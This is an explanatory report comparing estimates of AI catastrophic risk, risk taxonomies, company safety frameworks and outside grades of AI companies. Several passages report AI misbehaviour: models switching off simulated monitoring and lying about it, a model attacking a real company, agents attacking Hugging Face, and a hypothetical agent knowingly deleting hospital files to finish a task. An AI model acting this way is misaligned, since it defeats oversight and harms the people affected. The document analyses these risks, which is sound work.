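By the same method, Hinton's 10% to 20% over 30 years is between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Hubinger's figure implies a yearly risk at least 1.4 times as high as the top of that range, although it looks the same as Hinton's lower figure of 10%. Over 30 years, Hubinger's yearly risk would add up to at least 27%. Both men probably expect the risk to change over time. Hubinger considers present models fairly safe and fears superintelligence, so he probably places most of the risk late in the decade.

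People can also give different estimates of the overall risk because they disagree about how fast AI will advance, even if they agree about how dangerous AGI would be. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If nothing short of AGI could cause one, their estimate of the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%. Someone who agrees about the 15% but gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving would put the overall risk at 3%.

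The combined risk from several hazards depends on whether they are independent. If four independent hazards each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11.5%. But AI hazards may share a cause, such as a reckless race between companies. If the race would cause either all four catastrophes or none, the combined risk is only 3%.

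### What AI researchers said in 2023

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, a much wider group than the people who make headlines. In October 2023, they randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

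| Cause in the question | Period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | No limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 15.6%. A headline writer who quotes the mean instead of the median can therefore make the risk look about three times as high.

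The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The question about losing control may have brought a vivid story to mind. Because most people give round numbers, a small change of opinion can also move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer together.

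About 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Amodei and Hassabis have a similar mix of optimism and concern.

### Who answered, and what they meant

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If everyone else thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, published in October 2025, Grace gives good reasons to doubt that non-response bias was nearly that large. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought very little about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%, so having too many worried specialists in the sample cannot explain the result.

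What respondents meant by 5% is less clear. In another study, researchers gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for odds. These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way. Grace replies that somebody who meant one in a million would probably have written 0% or 1%. That is persuasive for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but it doesn't show how many of them were thinking of disempowerment rather than death. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%.

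Many specialists also know little about the arguments for catastrophic risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they haven't heard the arguments, or they may not have looked for them because they found the danger implausible.

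In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked nearly the same question of people at a Harvard talk by Soares about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median before the talk was already ten times the researchers' median, probably because worried people were more likely to attend. Kestin and Soares had also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

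Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to show that expertise protects against persuasion. But the newcomers' results do show that an hour of argument can change newcomers' estimates substantially, so an estimate from someone new to the subject may not last.

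### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers are not necessarily experts in prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar reported in a post written with the institute that the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

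The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, for which the experts' 8% was twice the superforecasters' 4%. Forecasters could draw on decades of crises and near misses involving nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, but had no comparable record for superintelligence.

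Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, puts the concerned group's estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the estimates were 32% and 1%. The concerned group's estimate was thus about 170 times the sceptics' for a catastrophe with no recovery, but only about 30 times for mass death.

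Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions settled so far. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

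The superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, which gives them a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI-caused extinction. But the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the rest. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and biological weapons, and accuracy over three years is weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

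The researchers in the 2023 survey also expected slower progress, giving AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years. OpenAI's model solved such a problem less than three years after the survey. The researchers could still be right about the danger, since better mathematics does not by itself make AI hostile, but people may have much less time to prepare than the researchers assumed.

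### Have specialists and forecasters moved closer together?

The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations several times a year. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, a far more gradual change than Amodei's "country of geniuses" would bring.

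The panel's most detailed forecasts of disaster date from May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Both groups thought that, if such an event happened, it had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the two estimates gives a chance of roughly one in three by 2035. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in essential infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

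The experts and superforecasters now also agree on the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030, which both put at 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports close median dates for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in nearly all office-type work, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

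The institute also asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a much larger disaster, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, under different rates of AI progress. If progress is slow, AI is still a capable assistant in 2030. If it is rapid, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
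|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's account of these results gives no matching medians for superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters have therefore converged on moderate disasters, but it is unclear whether they have also converged on the enormous ones that divided them most in 2022. Even with rapid progress, the 2026 expert panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 is slightly below the 12% from 2022. This does not necessarily mean that experts became less worried, because the two panels were made up of different people, and the earlier group had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity.

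Hubinger is far more pessimistic than the panel. He gives more than a 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade, while the median expert on the panel, assuming rapid progress, gives a 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger has access to unreleased models. The panel is broader, but it answered before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn. Those results make the rapid scenario more plausible, and experts who now expect it should raise their estimates towards those in the higher column.

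### Which hazards experts fear most

A single p(doom) doesn't show what people should guard against. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 separate risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert estimated the risks in their own field twice, once assuming that companies and governments took no new measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030:

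| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between companies or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, mainly because the threshold is far lower. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The Institute's threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, would mean over 800 million deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI is behind only some of those losses. An expert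 could therefore expect a "catastrophe" by 2030 without expecting anything close to the end of civilisation.

The probabilities also can't simply be added together, because the risks can overlap. A single AI-designed pandemic, for example, might count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results in this way.

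All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. No risk was chosen by a majority. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% concentration of power and 22% disinformation. Amodei ranks the seizure of power above destruction by individuals, whereas this panel leaned the other way, though by a margin too small to mean much. The order was different in the 2023 survey, which asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over 30 years. In that survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their people. Researchers could have rated a harm highly because they thought it severe or merely because they thought it likely, which may be why false information came first.

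The experts in the Delphi study disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power than about familiar harms such as cybercrime. They also disagreed much more about the chance of the worst outcomes than about the typical amount of harm. As with the gap between AI and nuclear war in 2022, opinions differ most where there are the fewest past cases to learn from.

Saeri and colleagues recruited some participants through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they are known to have invited, 163 completed the survey. The participants may well be more worried than other specialists, particularly because each estimated only the risks they knew best. This casts more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking, because a general tendency to worry would raise the estimates for all the risks.

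### Public opinion

The public worries about AI but is less likely than specialists to expect a major disaster. In the 2026 forecasts, the median member of the public put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 at 35%, about half the superforecasters' figure. Yet in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. People can support the statement and think disaster unlikely without contradiction, because even an unlikely disaster can be worth guarding against.

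Other fears are more common when people choose from a broad list. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state. Nationally, 64% of Americans shared it, and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. The most common hope was that AI would cure diseases such as cancer, and 48% placed this among their top three.

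## How safety organisations' lists of risks compare

Research organisations mostly group AI risks by what causes the harm, while AI companies group them by the abilities a model would need to cause it. A list of causes also suggests who is to blame and who should act.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England to provide a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Bengio chairs the series, and more than 100 experts helped with this edition, which appeared in February. It summarises existing research and recommends no policies. The senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, who fear human extinction, and Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology. Perhaps because its advisers' views differ so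 much, the report often describes disagreements between experts without settling them.

They sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to do harm, through crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: an AI system fails or acts against people's intentions. This group covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
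- Systemic risks: widespread use of AI harms society even if each system works. The two examples are disruption to jobs and damage to people's ability to make their own decisions.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The later edition omits these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. Their omission therefore does not mean that the experts consider them minor.

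Loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues think this would happen only if the systems had the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot, for example, has far fewer opportunities than an agent that can rent computers and run its own code.

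They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it. But agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers.

This verdict is based on evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within months, Anthropic reported agents completing 12-hour tasks, although the two figures may be based on different standards of reliability. OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so that attack was not a loss of control in this sense. The verdict still holds after the events of 2026, but the claim that agents fail at long tasks now supports it much less.

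### Lists based on causes and intentions

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, traces possible catastrophes to four sources. The first is malicious use, which includes bioterrorism and rulers using AI to entrench their power. The second is competition between armies or companies, which pushes them to use AI before it is safe and to hand more and more decisions to it. The third is organisational failure, in which accidents happen because a company or laboratory is careless or its systems are too complicated to manage. The fourth is rogue AI, which pursues aims that people did not give it.

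Organisational failures are an unusual category, and they fit much of what happened in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI researchers were training a model to write pleasant text and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The faulty program rewarded obscene text, so the model learned overnight to write it, and nobody stopped the training. The remedies are the same as in other dangerous industries: a culture in which staff report problems, independent checks, and several layers of protection in case one fails.

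Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sorts risks by who intends the harm and what the AI system knows. Its four categories are misuse, misalignment, mistakes (or accidents) and structural risks. A misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that it will cause harm.

The paper deals mainly with misuse and misalignment. It argues that ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks call for new institutions and agreements, which no developer can create alone. This focus makes sense for a company's research plan, but it leaves two of the four categories largely to others.

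Misalignment is also hard to tell apart from mistakes in practice, because investigators have to work out what a system knew. Claude Opus 4.7 was misaligned by this definition when it attacked a company that it had recognised as real. Claude Mythos 5 had talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, so it could have made a mistake, or it could have been misaligned and used that belief as an excuse.

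### One accident in three lists

An AI agent might delete files from a hospital's computer network, leaving doctors unable to open their patients' records for a day. The event's category in each list would depend on what investigators found.

| What investigators find | International AI Safety Report | Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal told the agent to attack the hospital | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse | Safeguards on the model and better hospital security |
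| The agent misunderstood an instruction from hospital staff | Malfunction (reliability) | Organisational failure | Mistake | Better testing, backups and tighter permissions |
| The agent knew it was not allowed to delete the files but did so to finish its task | Malfunction (reliability) | Rogue AI | Misalignment | Different training and closer monitoring |
| The developer skipped tests because its rivals were doing the same | An obstacle to managing risk, with no category of its own | Race | Structural risk | Rules that bind all developers |

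The third case would count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition only if nobody could stop the agent without enormous cost. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment has no such condition. Two people can therefore agree on the facts while one says that misalignment has already happened and the other says that loss of control has not.

Of the four findings, all but the criminal's attack could be true at once. The agent might have misread one instruction and knowingly broken another, after its developer had rushed it to market. Investigators using Google DeepMind's categories would look mostly at the model and its training. Hendrycks and colleagues would also ask who managed the project and why they were in a hurry. Bengio and colleagues would ask why the hospital had given the agent permission to delete files, a permission the hospital could revoke the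 same day. A court or regulator that gave the accident only one label would tend to excuse everyone who had contributed to it in other ways.

### The abilities that companies measure

In their safety frameworks, AI companies list some dangerous abilities and set capability thresholds for them. Each company tests its models and promises extra safeguards for any that reach a threshold. The table shows which dangers have thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July 2026. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that its framework was still the foundation of its approach.

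| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, for known and for new weapons | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour | No | No | Yes, but exploratory |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Related abilities under study | Yes | A lower-level threshold |

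Some of the differences match what the companies' leaders have said. Hassabis is the only one of the three who treats nuclear threats as a main concern, and only his company has a threshold for them. Amodei worries more about biological weapons than about cyberattacks, and Anthropic has a threshold for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. Companies can address a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and bans many uses under a separate policy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

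All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers this threshold reached if a model could replace all the company's researchers at a comparable cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, their effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. At double the rate of progress, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times a year. Amodei's statement in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" sounds close to this threshold, but it is not a measurement.

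The hospital accident would probably not trigger any of these rules. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Deleting files also takes no special skill, so a model far below every threshold could do it.

Thresholds commit a company to act before a disaster, but they are useful only if the promised action is clear. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not specified in 2025 what safeguards it would require at its highest level, "Critical". In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might reach that level, it was still strengthening its monitoring and containment. Bengio and colleagues write that such frameworks seldom state how large a risk is acceptable, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear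 power.

Competition has also weakened the promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead. The argument is reasonable for a single company, but the promise is weakest when several companies are equally advanced, which is when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest.

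Google DeepMind may accept more risk from a new model if another company's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, because the new model would then add little danger. If ten companies reasoned this way, each could truthfully say that its own model added little danger, but the public would face ten poorly protected models.

### How the leaders' fears match the lists

The next table shows where the hazards that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman have raised fit in the published lists, along with two others that they seldom stress. Where a list does not name a hazard, the table places it using that list's definitions. A dash means the hazard has no obvious place in that list.

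| Hazard | International AI Safety Report | Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind's 2025 paper | Companies with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Malicious use or races | Misuse | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Biological weapons | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse | All three |
| Nuclear threats | – | Malicious use or races | Misuse or structural | Google DeepMind |
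| Loss of control | Malfunction | Rogue AI | Misalignment | Anthropic; Google DeepMind at a lower level |
| Seizure or concentration of power | – | Malicious use | Misuse or structural | None |
| Job losses and inequality | Systemic | Races | Structural | None |
| Dependence on AI advice | Systemic | Races | Structural | None |
| Unforeseen effects | – | – | – | None |
| Loss of purpose | – | – | Structural | None |
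| Fraud | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse | None |
| *Seldom stressed:* unreliable systems | Malfunction | Organisational failure | Mistake | None |
| *Seldom stressed:* accidents inside AI companies | Malfunction | Organisational failure | Mistake or misalignment | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in part |

Biological weapons and loss of control appear on every list, and AI leaders treat both as main concerns. The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Many of the same researchers advise governments, write for non-profits and work at AI companies. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the International AI Safety Report.

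### What leaders fear but frameworks do not measure

Job losses, the concentration of power and the loss of purpose each worry at least one of the three leaders, but no company has a threshold for any of them. Testers look for dangerous abilities in a model, whereas these harms depend largely on how employers, governments and owners use it. The same model might replace accountants in one country and only help them in another.

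A company could still measure some of these effects. Anthropic already studies which jobs its models affect, but no finding would oblige it to act. OpenAI has proposed benefits that rise automatically once job losses pass a set level, which is a kind of threshold, but governments would have to pay them. A threshold for loss of purpose is harder to set, since nobody has proposed how much lost meaning should make a developer stop. Nobody can set a threshold for an unforeseen effect, although Google DeepMind reviews its list of dangers at least once a year and may add new ones.

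The most serious omission is the use of AI to seize power, which Amodei and Altman both rank among the worst dangers and which their own companies could attempt. Anthropic comes closest to addressing it. It recommends that once AI can automate research, developers prevent even their most privileged insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on using it. It also wants strong evidence that nobody has deliberately trained a model to have dangerous goals, which would help against the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not. For its own part, it plans to keep records of all important development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

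Google DeepMind is less worried about its own staff. It thinks background checks and limits on access are enough to stop insiders from misusing models that have reached its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. This may be true of an ordinary employee, but it is less convincing for a senior executive, who might be able to change those limits.

### What organisations stress but leaders seldom mention

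Bengio and colleagues devote a section to fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, which have already hurt many people. In the leaders' main warnings, fraud comes up only in Altman's answer to a bank regulator's question. A minority of companies include such harms in their frameworks. The chip-maker Nvidia, for example, covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the Canadian company Cohere covers child sexual abuse material.

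The leaders say even less about unreliable systems. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Lawyers have filed documents that cited court cases a chatbot invented. Such errors are more dangerous when agents make them, because agents can act before anybody checks their work, and one agent's error can spread to other agents that rely on its work. AI systems have generally become more reliable, but Bengio and colleagues found no combination of methods that made them reliable enough for the most critical uses.

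AI leaders talk less about fraud and errors partly because interviewers usually ask them about the worst that could happen, and a false medical answer does not threaten civilisation. They also have a commercial reason. Fraud and errors come from products that their companies already sell, so discussing them invites lawsuits and puts off customers, while warning about future superintelligence carries much less of that risk. Small failures still deserve attention because they can reveal larger problems. A company that cannot stop an agent from inventing a murder tip has reason to doubt that it could control a far more capable one.

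The leaders said little about accidents inside their own companies until the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in made the subject hard to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues had given such accidents a separate category three years earlier. Thresholds that apply only when a company releases a model cannot prevent these accidents. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI and Google DeepMind's lower-level threshold both cover a company's own risky use of a model, which is an important improvement.

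### How outsiders grade the companies

Since companies write their own frameworks and judge their own compliance, several outside organisations have tried to check them. The broadest attempt is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts, including Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies, each expert covering the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

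| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

"Existential safety" means being prepared to control AI that matches or surpasses people. The reviewers thought even the leading companies had no credible plan for this, which agrees with what Hubinger said about Anthropic. They also criticised practices that affect the risk of accidents inside companies. For instance, OpenAI said outside testing finished only after its staff had used a model widely for some time.

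The institute relied mostly on public information and could not verify what companies told it, so a careful but secretive company may get a worse grade than a careless one that publishes a lot. Sharing information is also one of the six graded areas, so a company can raise its score by publishing more, without changing any of its models. Improving from B− to A in that area would add 1.3 points there and about 0.22 overall, which is most of the gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

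The institute is not a neutral judge. Its 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium on frontier AI, so he could be expected to give a low grade to any company trying to build AGI. Readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed because the institute does not publish their individual grades. The broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores, because companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework.

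The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. OpenAI later paused several times and Anthropic delayed its next model, which shows that a company may stop even after weakening its promise to do so. But both companies chose when to stop and restart, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them.
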